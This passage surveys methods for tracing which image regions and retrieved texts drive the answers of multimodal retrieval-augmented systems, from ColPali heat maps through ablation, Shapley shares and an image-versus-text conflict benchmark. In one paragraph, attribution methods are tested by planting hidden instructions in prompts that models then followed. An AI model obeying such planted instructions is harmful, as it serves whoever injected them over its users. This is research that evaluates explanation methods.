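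Shortcuts that save storage or time also make it harder to tell which parts of a page led to its retrieval. *ColPali* reports that merging similar patch vectors reduced their number by two-thirds and kept 97.8% of retrieval performance, but a merged vector may represent patches scattered across the page. Georgiou's system first averages all the patch vectors of a page into one, searches the collection with these averages, and computes late-interaction scores only for the best candidates. If the search on averages eliminates the right page, heat maps of the remaining pages won't show why.

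### Patch vectors and page regions

The heat map shows which patch vectors matched the question, but the words or shapes under the bright patches did not necessarily cause the retrieval. ColPali's vision encoder mixes information across patches, then passes the resulting vectors through a language model. Unlike most generators, this model does not apply a causal mask to the image, so every patch can take information from every other. The vector stored for a blank margin can therefore contain information about the heading. If that vector is the best match for "church", the heat map highlights the margin, even though covering the heading, rather than the margin, might lower the score.

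According to *NeoMME*, common image encoders sometimes produce unusually large vectors for background patches, and these vectors seem to hold information about the whole image instead of the patch itself. Such vectors may explain some of the bright background patches on its maps, so the paper treats the maps as a qualitative diagnostic and not a complete explanation of the retrieval score.

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, make the same argument about context and add the broader objection that cosine similarity has no direct link to the model's decision. This seems too strong for a late-interaction retriever, which computes its score directly by summing each query token's highest similarity. The objection holds for page regions, because the similarity map doesn't show how the score would change if a region were different. It holds even more clearly for the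 answer the generator writes later.

The generator receives the page as a picture and computes its own vectors from it, without using ColPali's similarities. In the electricity example, the patches that match "hour" cover labels that would look much the same on any hourly chart. Answering the question requires finding the highest point of the plotted data. A heat map centred on the labels could therefore appear whether the generator read the peak correctly, misread it, or answered without using the page.

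### How well the maps locate things

Zimmermann and Boussard tested whether the maps at least point to the right place. They drew artificial pages as grids that matched each model's own patches and made one patch the target. Their four datasets become gradually more like documents:

- a blank white grid with one black patch;
- a blank grid with one word in the target patch;
- a grid with one word in the target patch and a different word in all the others;
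- a grid with the target word surrounded by unrelated filler text.

They moved the target through every position on the grid and recorded four measures. Accuracy is 1 if the brightest patch is a target patch and 0 otherwise. The score is the average similarity of the target patches. Rank is the share of patches brighter than the best target patch, so a rank of 0.03 on a grid of 100 patches means three patches are brighter. Distance is the gap between the brightest patch and the nearest target patch, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal.

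The three models were ColPali, ColQwen (a similar retriever built on a different language model) and Gemma 3, a general vision-language model without retrieval training. On the blank grids, ColPali's accuracy was zero at every position. The black patch was never the brightest, although Zimmermann and Boussard report that it was often among the brightest few. They traced part of this failure to an O-shaped group of patches near the bottom left, where the output of ColPali's vision encoder was abnormal whatever the page contained. ColQwen's accuracy varied greatly with the target's position, from 0 to 1 on blank grids and from 0 to 0.5 on single-word grids, with a gradient towards the bottom-left corner.

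As the pages became more like real text, both retrievers' accuracy rose, and when the brightest patch was wrong, it was usually closer to the target. This makes sense because they were trained on real documents, and a black square on white is unlike anything a user would search for. Distractor words related in meaning to the target slightly worsened ColPali's and ColQwen's results and improved Gemma's. Zimmermann and Boussard suspect that training for late interaction makes a retriever more easily confused by similar words, but they used only ten related and ten unrelated word pairs, so this remains a guess.

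The blank-grid failure is also easy to overinterpret. When a white patch was brightest on ColPali's map, its vector did match the query token best, so the map showed the similarities correctly. The mistake was to infer that a bright patch marks visible content at that spot. The experiment also did not measure whether covering the target would have changed the page's score. Because all the pages were synthetic, it can't show how often maps mislead people who search actual reports and manuals. Zimmermann and Boussard call for tests on scanned documents.

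Georgiou's study tested the maps on 1,619 questions about research papers in which annotators had drawn a box around the evidence. Text-recognition software divided the correct page into regions such as paragraphs and tables, and the merged heat map ranked them. With ColQwen3-4B, a later retriever of the same family, the top region overlapped the annotated box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 59.7% of the questions. A model twice the size scored almost the same (59.8%), and a much smaller one reached 45.5%. In 414 of the 487 failures that Georgiou analysed, the map was not the cause, because the software had not produced any region that fitted the box.

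Georgiou compares these figures with about 6.7% for a random choice, assuming 15 regions per page. This is a weak comparison because the main experiment gives each region the score of its highest-scoring patch, which favors large regions. Always picking the largest region might also do much better than 6.7%. The results vary by subject, from 78.1% for electrical engineering papers to 28.7% for mathematics, where the evidence tends to be smaller. Even a perfect hit rate would only measure support, since the retriever could still have chosen the page for its title.

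### Relevance and usefulness

An item can match the query well without helping the generator answer it. *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a dog's breed. One candidate picture scores high because the dog in it also has its tongue out, but that dog is a different breed, so the picture doesn't help answer the question. A heat map would at best show that the tongue caused the match.

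Luo and colleagues define the utility of an item *c* by how far it shifts the generator's probabilities for the possible answers *y*:

U(c) = Σ P(y | c, q) · ln [ P(y | c, q) ÷ P(y | q) ], with the sum over all answers y.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the item changes nothing. It measures influence but does not distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose that without any retrieved item the generator gives the correct answer, "1893", a probability of 0.8 and "1911" a probability of 0.2. Passage A raises the probability of "1893" to 0.95, for a utility of about 0.09. Passage B, about the wrong church, lowers it to 0.3, for a utility of about 0.58. By this formula, the misleading passage is about six times as useful as the correct one. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the candidates include no harmful items, which is a large assumption for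 a collection with many lookalikes.

They also don't compute the formula in practice, because a generator has far too many possible answers. Instead, they show each candidate image to a small vision-language model, ask whether it is helpful for answering the query, and rank the images by the score the model gives to the word "True". This score estimates how helpful an image is, rather than measuring its influence on the generator's answer. The method chooses images fairly well. On MRAG-Bench, a set of 1,353 questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 59.35% correctly without retrieved images, 65.56% with the one image that the small model ranked highest, and 64.82% with an image that human annotators had marked as relevant.

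When CLIP, a widely used model for comparing pictures and text, selected the image by similarity, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.80%, lower than with no image. Four of the five generators tested did worse with images selected by the smallest CLIP model than without retrieval. These drops were small, at most 1.92 points or about 26 questions, and on a second benchmark the same CLIP model's selections improved all five generators' scores. Relevance therefore has some value as a guide but is unreliable. Additional relevant images do not always help either. On the second benchmark, InternVL3.5-8B scored 64.04% with one annotated image and 57.89% with three.

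Averages also conceal cases in which retrieval turned a right answer wrong. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, used the user's photograph to search Google for similar images and gave the generator a screenshot of the results. They sorted questions by whether the answer was right with the screenshot, without it, both or neither. They call the questions that the generator got right only without it "harmful samples". In one of these, a user asks for the family of a plant. Without the screenshot the generator correctly names the Lamiaceae, or mint family. With it, the generator replies that the plant is "in the horehound family". (Horehound is itself a member of the mint family, so the retrieved pictures may have been closer to the truth than the answer was.)

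Adding the screenshots to the prompt raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Idefics2 on OK-VQA, a set of questions that rely largely on general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 58.7% to 56.7%. An average gain can hide many samples where the screenshot hurt. If retrieval corrects ten answers in a hundred and makes seven others wrong, accuracy still rises by three points. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the generator's internal vectors to decide when to leave the screenshot out, which raised the Idefics2 result to 60.1%. In most other cases, the classifier improved accuracy by less than one point over always using the screenshot.

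### Rerunning the retriever

The most direct way to find out which part of an image led to a retrieval is to change that part and search again. Zimmermann and Boussard recommend tests of this kind, such as covering a patch, because they measure the part's effect on the results rather than its similarity score. The method also works for retrievers that store one vector per image and so have no patch similarities to display.

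For the church, an investigator first runs the search on the original photograph and saves the ranked list with its scores. The investigator then covers the tower and searches again with the same question and collection. If passage A falls from first place to fourth and passage B rises to first, the tower distinguished the two churches for this retriever. If covering the sky doesn't change the list, the sky had either no effect on this search or too small an effect to alter the ranking. When the system searches in stages, the investigator has to rerun all of them, including any reranker, because covering the tower may change the name found in the first stage and therefore every text fetched in the second.

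To test how a paragraph in a page image affected retrieval, the investigator has to cover it on the page, encode the page again and recompute the page's score against the unchanged collection. Deleting the stored vectors under the paragraph tests only those vectors' contribution to the score, as in the three-patch example, because the remaining vectors still contain information from the paragraph. If the two tests give different results, that information probably reached the score through vectors elsewhere on the page.

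A simple measure of the change is the share of the original items that the new search also returns. If four of five items are the same, the overlap is 0.8. This figure can be misleading, since the missing item may be passage A, the only one with the right date. It also doesn't measure changes in score. A page that leads by a wide margin can lose much of its score and stay first, so an unchanged list does not prove that the covered region had no effect.

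Covering a region can itself affect retrieval. A grey rectangle adds an edge and a blank area that were not in the original, and the abnormal patches in ColPali suggest that blank areas can influence a retriever. Covering other regions of the same size gives a baseline, and repeating the test with a blur or a plausible fill shows whether the result depends on the type of covering. Redundant features are harder to deal with. If the church has two identical towers, covering either one may change nothing, and only covering both will show that the retriever relied on them. For the lookalike problem, the most informative edit may be to paste in the other church's tower, which changes the feature in question but still leaves a picture of a church.

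A change in the retrieved list may not change the answer. To measure how the change in retrieval affects the answer, the investigator gives the generator the newly retrieved items along with the original, uncovered photograph. Any change in the answer or its probability then comes from the retrieved items. Covering the photograph for the generator as well would mix this effect with the effect of what the generator can see. Removing evidence from the generator's prompt is a separate experiment.

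## Measuring influence by removing or replacing evidence

To find out how much a passage influenced the generator's answer, an experimenter can remove the passage and see how much less probable the answer becomes. This is an ablation, a test that removes, masks or replaces part of the input or the model to measure the effect. Unlike a citation, the result doesn't depend on the model's own account of its sources.

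### One removal at a time

The experimenter first runs the system normally and saves the answer *y* with the photograph, question and retrieved items. A second run leaves out one source *s*, which can be a passage or a region of the image. The generator does not write a new answer in this run. Instead, the experimenter feeds it the saved answer one token at a time and records the probability it gives to each next token. The effect of the removal is

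D(s) = log p(y | all sources) − log p(y | all sources except s).

If D(s) is 1.1, the answer is a third as likely without the source. If D(s) is negative, the source made the answer less likely.

Keeping the answer fixed makes the two runs comparable. If the generator wrote a new answer each time, it might reply "1893" in one run and "It was finished in 1893" in the other, and the difference in probability would partly reflect the wording. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) hold the original output fixed for this reason in their study of text-only systems, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*.

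Keeping the answer fixed can also hide influence. Suppose the system writes "The church was completed in 1893. It is 133 years old." To attribute only the second sentence, the experimenter leaves the first in place, so the model can compute the age from it even without passage A. D(A) for the second sentence may be close to zero, although the age ultimately comes from the passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a birth year and an age. The problem is likely to be worse in models that write long reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning may copy the date early. The experimenter can avoid it by measuring D(A) over the whole response, or over the words where the date first appears.

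Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In another example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole passages is safer but gives a coarser attribution.

### Random removals and a fitted model

Removing sources one at a time fails when two of them contain the same information, because the generator can use whichever is left. Such overlap is probably common. Koopman (2026) points out in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that the content that helps answer a question may appear in several retrieved documents, in the same or different words.

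ContextCite, a method for text-only models, removes sources in random combinations. Each source, usually a sentence, has a one-in-two chance of staying in the prompt. After each run, the software records the probability of the saved answer. It then fits a linear model,

logit p(y | v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

in which vᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it was absent, and logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The logit can take any value, so it suits a linear model better than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source *i*.

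The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

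Suppose the prompt contains passage A and a copy of it, and the logit of "1893" is 4 higher when at least one of them is present. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so single removals give both a score of 0. Some of the random runs omit both, so a linear fit (ignoring the penalty) gives each a weight of 2. These weights correctly predict that the logit falls by 4 when both are removed, but they also predict a fall of 2 when only one is removed, and the logit doesn't change in that case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail here. They suggest checking whether the scores predict the effects of a few removals held out of the fit.

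The ContextCite evaluation uses two measures. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the effects of random removals predicted by the attribution scores and the measured effects. The top-*k* drop is the fall in log-probability when the *k* highest-scoring sources are removed. On three benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and single removals. Average attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

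Removing evidence can reveal influences that a reader would not look for. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about a town in New York State, ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to one sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. A search for supporting evidence would have missed that sentence because it doesn't support anything in the reply.

### Masking regions of an image

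Deleting part of an image, unlike deleting a sentence from a prompt, leaves a gap that has to be filled with something. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by blocking attention to the chosen region. In every layer and attention head, the method sets the score for each image token in the region to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights. Since exp(−∞) = 0, those tokens get zero weight, and the remaining weights rescale to sum to one. All the tokens keep their positions in the sequence.

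Kang and colleagues describe this as cleanly removing the region's influence. That is true only from the language model onwards, because the vision encoder may already have spread information about a church tower, for example, to the tokens around it. Covering the tower in the photograph before encoding would remove that information too, but would add a visible patch.

vStream gives region attributions while the model is still writing. It first groups image tokens into 16 to 128 regions that roughly follow objects and blocks of text. After each reasoning step, it averages the attention from that step to each region, separately for every head in every layer. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads therefore yields 1,152 numbers per region. A linear formula converts these into a predicted fall in log-probability, which the user sees while the model writes the next step.

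Kang and colleagues learned the weights in that formula from real removals. They masked 32 random combinations of regions in each of 2,000 examples, measured the resulting falls, and trained the formula to predict them. Once trained, the formula needs no further removals, since the model computes the attention weights anyway. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) had already used attention in a similar way for text.

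They compared vStream with direct removal of each region on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Measure | Direct removal | vStream |
|---|---|---|
| LDS | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Top-5 drop | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Time per token | 150 ms | 2.1 ms |

The loss of accuracy is small for a 71-fold gain in speed. Direct removal itself reaches an LDS of only 0.72, presumably because the score includes removals of several regions at once, whose combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear formula may miss cases where one feature matters only if another is present.

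The training data are a bigger weakness for investigating errors, because the formula learned only from examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model went on to answer incorrectly, the match between predicted and actual effects deteriorated about a fifth of the way through its reasoning. The attributions are therefore least reliable for wrong answers, which are the ones people are most likely to investigate. Training material also matters for page scans. On one model, a formula trained on mathematics problems had an LDS of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. The method also covers only image regions, so it can't compare a photograph with a retrieved passage.

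### Dividing an answer between image and text

Comparing the influence of the image with that of the retrieved text requires four runs of the model: with both, without the image, without the text, and without either. The question stays in the prompt in every run. D(image), D(text) and D(both) are the drops in the answer's log-probability, relative to the first run, when the image, the text, or both are removed.

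D(image) and D(text) rarely add up to D(both). The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect by averaging over the possible orders of removal. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give the formula for two sources:

share(image) = ½ · [ D(image) + D(both) − D(text) ]

share(text) = ½ · [ D(text) + D(both) − D(image) ].

They use it to calibrate VTRACE, a method for tracing evidence inside the model. In their version, "text" means the whole prompt, so removing it also removes the question. The text's share therefore includes the effect of knowing which question to answer. Keeping the question fixed limits the share to the effect of the retrieved material.

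Suppose D measures the effect of removing evidence, with D(image) = 1, D(text) = 3 and D(both) = 5. Removing the image first has an effect of 1, and removing it after the text has an effect of 5 − 3 = 2. The image's share is the average, 1.5. For the text, the two effects are 3 and 5 − 1 = 4, so its share is 3.5. The shares add up to 5, the effect of removing both.

The shares do not show whether the two sources duplicate each other or depend on each other. For that, the experimenter also needs the interaction,

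interaction = D(image) + D(text) − D(both).

It is negative when the sources overlap and positive when the answer needs them together.

| Case | D(image) | D(text) | D(both) | Share of image | Share of text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Redundant sources | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −3.8 |
| Jointly necessary sources | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | +4 |

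The photograph and passage A would be redundant if the photograph showed a stone over the door with the date 1893 and the passage gave the same date. Removing either source would make the answer only about 10% less likely, but removing both would make it 55 times less likely. The photograph and the retrieved text would be jointly necessary if the text listed completion dates for a dozen churches and only the photograph showed which church the user meant. Either source alone would then make the answer no more likely than the question alone does.

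A summary such as "image 50%, text 50%" would fit both redundant sources and sources that are both necessary, although the two cases need different fixes. If the sources are redundant and the date in the text is wrong, correcting the text may not change the answer, because the model can still read the date on the stone. If both sources are necessary, a mistake in either can make the answer wrong.

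Percentages are also a problem when a source lowers the answer's probability. If the image's share were 3 and the text's were −1, the image would account for 150% of the effect. Reporting the three falls and the interaction avoids this, and a negative D(text) shows that the retrieved text made the answer less likely.

The photograph's share can also include model memory, since removing the photograph removes the cue by which the model recognises the church.

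In earlier vision-language research, *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) used Shapley values to replace an older measure, the loss of accuracy when the image is missing. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, and also answers wrongly without the picture, its accuracy doesn't change, so the older measure suggests that the picture didn't matter. MM-SHAP estimates a Shapley value for every image patch and text token, drops the signs, and adds up the values for each input type. By this measure, CLIP relied on image and text about equally, LXMERT (an early model for questions about images) relied more on the image, and variants of a third model, ALBEF, relied more on the text. Dropping the signs keeps each input type's share between 0 and 100%, but it hides whether a patch or token raised or lowered the score, and the totals don't measure interactions between inputs.

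In *MultiSHAP*, Wang and Wang (2025) later computed interactions between individual image patches and words. For each pair, they compare the model's scores with both present, with only the patch, with only the word and with neither, and average over random selections of the other patches and words. With only two sources, this equals the interaction above up to a constant factor. They tested the method on CLIP and two question-answering models, none of which is a retrieval-augmented generator.

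Wang and Wang's results show that negative interactions can be hard to interpret. One model correctly answered "No" to the question "Are both dogs white?", and its interactions were mostly negative. Wang and Wang suggest that the negative values on the white dog helped the model by filtering out misleading evidence. But by their definition, a negative value can mean either conflict or redundancy, so the map alone can't confirm this explanation.

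### More sources, more runs

With *n* sources, exact Shapley values require a run for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. One photograph and five passages need 64 runs, and adding five more passages raises that to 2,048. For larger sets, Randl and colleagues therefore run only a sample of the combinations, such as 100 of the 1,024 for ten documents. They also leave out one step of a standard approximation because that step assumes sources are independent, and retrieved documents often overlap.

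The runs can be done in parallel, and one set covers every statement in the same answer. Even so, ContextCite with 32 removals needs about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. A smaller model can replace the original during the removals, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that attributions from smaller substitutes match the original model's less closely.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by using a language model to break the answer into key points and score how well each source supports them. The software then divides up those scores. A Shapley value is a share of whatever quantity is divided, so these values measure each source's support for the answer rather than its influence on it.

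### What to put in place of the missing evidence

ContextCite deletes sentences. MM-SHAP and MultiSHAP set image patches to zero and replace words with a mask token, and VTRACE substitutes the model's padding vector. Each choice gives a different comparison, so D can change with the choice.

Suppose the model assigns "1893" a probability of 0.6 with passage A in the prompt, 0.2 with A deleted, and 0.05 with A replaced by passage B, which is about the lookalike church. Deleting A lowers the log-probability by ln 3, or about 1.1, and replacing it with B lowers it by ln 12, or about 2.5. The extra 1.4 comes from adding B, which supplies a rival date. An unrelated passage of similar length is a better replacement for measuring the loss of A, because it keeps the prompt's length and layout without suggesting another answer. Passages that contradict the image are useful for a separate test of how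 the model settles a disagreement.

An image is usually replaced with a blank picture, a blurred copy or a different photograph. Blurring removes fine detail but may leave the outline of the church, so a small fall could mean that the outline was enough. A photograph of another church replaces the building's identity with a new one, just as passage B introduced a new date.

A blank image has a different drawback. A model's training data probably contains few questions about "this church" paired with a grey rectangle, so the model may become more likely to reply that it can't see a church, which leaves less probability for every date. An experimenter can detect this by also scoring a rival answer. Suppose the probability of "1893" falls from 0.6 to 0.15 and that of "1911" from 0.2 to 0.05. Both log-probabilities have fallen by ln 4, or about 1.4, and "1893" is still three times as likely as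 "1911". The blank image has made the model less likely to give either date without affecting its choice between them.

When evidence is replaced, an attribution method can credit the replacement for the answer. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. Kamalov hid costly test results from the records of 307 people and compared five ways of handling the gaps. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to tests whose results the model never received. The lowest figure came from a method that marked the data as missing. The model had no retriever or text generator, so these percentages don't carry over to retrieval-augmented vision-language models, but the same problem applies to them because a blank image or a row of padding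 is still an input that the model processes.

As with covering parts of a photograph for the retriever, a result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of replacement.

### The route that these tests miss

All these removals leave the retrieved items unchanged, so they do not measure the photograph's influence on the search. In the earlier example with two passages, the probability of "1893" fell from 0.69 to 0.55 when the photograph was hidden from the retriever, and to 0.66 when it was hidden from the generator. Hiding it from both gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. In log-probability, the falls are 0.23, 0.04 and 0.32 respectively. Removing the photograph only at the generator therefore captures about a seventh of its total effect.

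The Shapley formula also works for these two routes. The share of the retrieval route is ½ × (0.23 + 0.32 − 0.04) ≈ 0.25, and the share of the direct route is ½ × (0.04 + 0.32 − 0.23) ≈ 0.07. Measuring these numbers in a real system requires a new search with the photograph replaced.

None of the methods above gives a single figure for a photograph's influence through both the retriever and the generator. Randl and colleagues come closest, but they explain the two parts separately, in text-only systems, and their explanations do not combine into one figure. They found that generators often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on one ranked lower, and in some set-ups such mismatches affected over 70% of queries. A retriever's ranking is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the generator used.

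### Testing an attribution by deletion and insertion

Removal can also test attributions from other methods, such as attention or gradients. A deletion test removes tokens or regions in order of attribution score, highest first, and records the probability of the saved answer after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the items in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early and gives a large area.

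Suppose a photograph has three regions, the tower, the door and the sky, and the answer's probability is 0.8. One attribution method ranks them in that order, and removing them one after another lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A second method ranks them in reverse order, and the probability falls to 0.75, 0.7 and 0.1. With straight lines between the points and the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the areas under the two curves are 0.32 and 0.63. The first method does better because its area is smaller.

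Redundant and jointly necessary sources affect deletion and insertion tests differently. With the redundant sources in the earlier table, deleting the first source barely changes the answer's probability, while inserting either one restores nearly all of it. With the jointly necessary sources, deleting one removes the whole effect and inserting one restores none of it. A poor deletion curve with a good insertion curve may therefore indicate duplicate evidence rather than a bad attribution.

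A more basic objection is that these tests favour methods built on the same operation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that single removal is an "oracle" for the top-1 drop, since it ranks sources by the same quantity that the drop measures. Kang and colleagues train their formula to predict the effects of masking and then score it on those effects. VTRACE sets the balance between image and text by padding out each one, and Yuan and colleagues evaluate it with deletion and insertion. If padding disrupts the model's output for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the disruption can affect both the attribution and the test result, making them agree.

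One reply is that influence means the effect of changing or removing a source, so a test of influence has to change or remove something. Removal-based methods also do not automatically score well on these tests. ContextCite fits its weights on one set of random removals and has to predict the effects of others, and its LDS was lower when the sources were single words, which depend on each other more than sentences do. Methods that remove nothing can also score well. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the model, had an average LDS of 0.71 on Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.72 for vStream.

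Testing on held-out removals addresses overfitting but not side effects shared by the fitting and test removals, because both sets use the same kind of removal. An experimenter can reduce this problem by fitting with one kind of removal and testing with another, for example by masking attention for the fit and covering pixels for the test.

Planted evidence gives a more independent check, because the experimenter knows the cause of the answer in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in texts and kept the cases in which the model followed them. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 such cases on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of cases in two much smaller sets on Phi-3-mini. It tended to miss the planted text when the instruction had changed only a detail of the answer, such as the kind of pool a player was famous for. An experimenter could run a similar test on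 photographs by painting a false date on the stone over the church door, keeping the cases in which the model repeats it, and checking whether the attribution picks out the stone.

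## How models weigh an image against retrieved text that contradicts it

Editing the image to put a false date on the stone over the church door also shows which source the model follows. If the stone shows 1911 and passage A gives 1893, the model's answer indicates which one it used. A question for which the image and the retrieved text give different answers is called a conflict item. When both sources give the same date, removing either one may not change the answer, and conflict items avoid this problem.

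A model that follows the text on a conflict item is not necessarily wrong. If the photograph is so blurry that the model's best guess at the carved date is 1898, and a clear passage about the right church gives 1893, the model should answer 1893. If the date is legible in the photograph and the passage is about the lookalike church, the model should follow the image. Counting how often a model follows the text doesn't distinguish these cases. A fairer test first measures how strongly each source alone influences the model's answer, then checks whether its answer with both sources is consistent with those measurements.

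### The GIB-200K benchmark

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) built GIB-200K, a benchmark for such a test. It contains 200,000 questions about photographs from the public collections COCO and Visual Genome. A third of the questions ask about an object ("What animal is shown in the image?"), a third about a colour, and a third about a spatial relation such as "on" or "left of". Every answer comes from a fixed list, so software can score it without a language model as judge.

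Each question has a correct document, usually a COCO caption that mentions the answer. The researchers made a misleading document, or hard negative, by replacing the answer in that caption with a close alternative, such as another animal, a similar colour or the opposite relation. "A brown horse stands in a field" might become "A brown cow stands in a field". The prompt lists these sentences under the heading "Retrieved documents", although no retriever fetched them.

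Running every model on all the questions would have cost too much, so Basavaraj and Chandel fixed a set of 2,000 in advance and asked each one under several conditions:

- the photograph with the correct document (the "clean" condition);
- the photograph with the correct document and 1, 5 or 20 misleading ones;
- the photograph, clear or blurred, with a misleading document only (the conflict condition);
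- the photograph without documents, either clear, blurred or cropped to show as little as 5% of the object;
- a heavily blurred photograph with the correct document, alone or among 20 misleading ones.

The tests covered four open-weight models. "Adverse accuracy" in the table is the average of accuracy under misleading retrieval, degraded images and conflict, with equal weight for each.

| Model | Clean | Correct document and 20 misleading ones | Misleading document only, clear photograph | Adverse accuracy |
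|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (8 billion parameters) | 92.7% | 48.7% | 54% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 94.2% | 36.6% | 44% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion) | 93.9% | 28.1% | 32% | 48.6% |
| LLaVA-0.5B (0.5 billion) | 92.5% | 20.2% | 24% | 41.3% |

Adverse accuracy is hard to interpret because it mixes avoidable errors with unavoidable ones. A model can't be expected to name an object when only a twentieth of it is in the picture. Clean accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the models use images. The four models scored between 95% and 97% when the photograph was heavily blurred and the correct document was in the prompt, slightly higher than with a clear photograph.

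Blur and misleading documents together also lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. The reported figures imply that accuracy fell to between 5% and 10% when the photograph was heavily blurred and only one of the 21 documents was correct. Picking a document at random would score about 5%. The extra loss is therefore to be expected when the image is too blurred to identify the correct document, and it isn't evidence of a separate weakness in the models.

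Basavaraj and Chandel also ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 of the questions, using only the clean and conflict conditions. It answered 96.8% correctly with the correct document. With the misleading one, it answered 60.2% correctly, and 33.8% of its answers followed the false text. The problem is not confined to small open models. Google's interface gave no token probabilities, so this run can't be part of the analysis that follows, and the researchers note that others can't reproduce it exactly.

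### Comparing models with an ideal observer

To judge whether a model should have followed the text, Basavaraj and Chandel used a standard from research on how people combine sight and touch. An ideal observer applies Bayes' rule to the image *I* and the text *T*. If the two are independent pieces of evidence once the answer *y* is given, then

P(y | I, T) ∝ P(I | y) · P(T | y) · P(y).

Let *a* be the answer that the image supports and *b* the document's claim. Dividing the expression for *b* by the expression for *a* and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With LO for the log-odds ln[P(b)/P(a)], and LO(∅) for the model's preference when it has neither source, the result is

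LO(I, T) − LO(∅) = [LO(I) − LO(∅)] + [LO(T) − LO(∅)].

The first bracket is the image evidence, x_I, which is normally negative because it favours *a*. The second is the text evidence, x_T, which is normally positive. An ideal observer adds them.

Measuring these terms takes the same four runs as dividing an answer between image and text, except that each run records the odds between two answers instead of the probability of one. The researchers offered *a* and *b* as options, in both orders, and used a plain grey picture in place of a missing photograph. They then fitted two weights for each model,

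LO(I, T) − LO(∅) ≈ w_I · x_I + w_T · x_T.

For an ideal observer, the text weight w_T and the image weight w_I are both 1. A ratio w_T/w_I above 1 means that the model gives the text too much weight relative to its image evidence, a bias called "Knowledge Inertia". A ratio below 1 means that it gives the text too little relative weight, which is called "Sensory Capture".

Ordinary regression would underestimate both weights, because random error in x_I and x_T pulls fitted weights towards zero. The researchers estimated this error from the differences between the two option orders and corrected for it. On simulated models with true weights of 0.7 and 1.6, the corrected estimates averaged 0.70 and 1.64, while ordinary regression gave 0.45 and 1.20.

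| Model | w_I | w_T | w_T/w_I | Average odds of the text's answer under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 3.72 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 2.71 |

Suppose the image evidence for one question is −2.2, the text evidence is +2, and the model has no preference without them. The ideal sum is −0.2, which narrowly favours the image and gives the text's answer a probability of 0.45. With LLaVA-1.6's weights, the sum is 0.63 × (−2.2) + 0.78 × 2 ≈ +0.17, which favours the text and gives its answer a probability of 0.54. With InternVL3's weights, the sum is about −0.76 and the text's answer has a probability of 0.32. If blur weakens the image evidence to −0.5, all three sums are positive, and following the text is correct by the standard of the ideal sum.

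The last two columns of the table measure different things. Qwen2-VL weighted the two sources almost equally, but it usually favoured the image's answer, with average odds of 0.58, because its image evidence was stronger than its text evidence. InternVL3 underweighted the text, but this seems to have reduced its accuracy little when it needed the document, since it still scored 97% with a correct document and a heavily blurred photograph.

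The ideal-observer test checks only how a model combines its evidence, so a model can pass it while treating every document as nearly certain. If the text evidence is +6 and a clear photograph contributes −3, the ideal sum is +3, which favors the false document. The test does not assess whether one unsigned sentence deserves that much confidence. Simple addition also describes these models only loosely, since the unweighted sum explained 35% to 56% of the variation in their combined preferences (R²).

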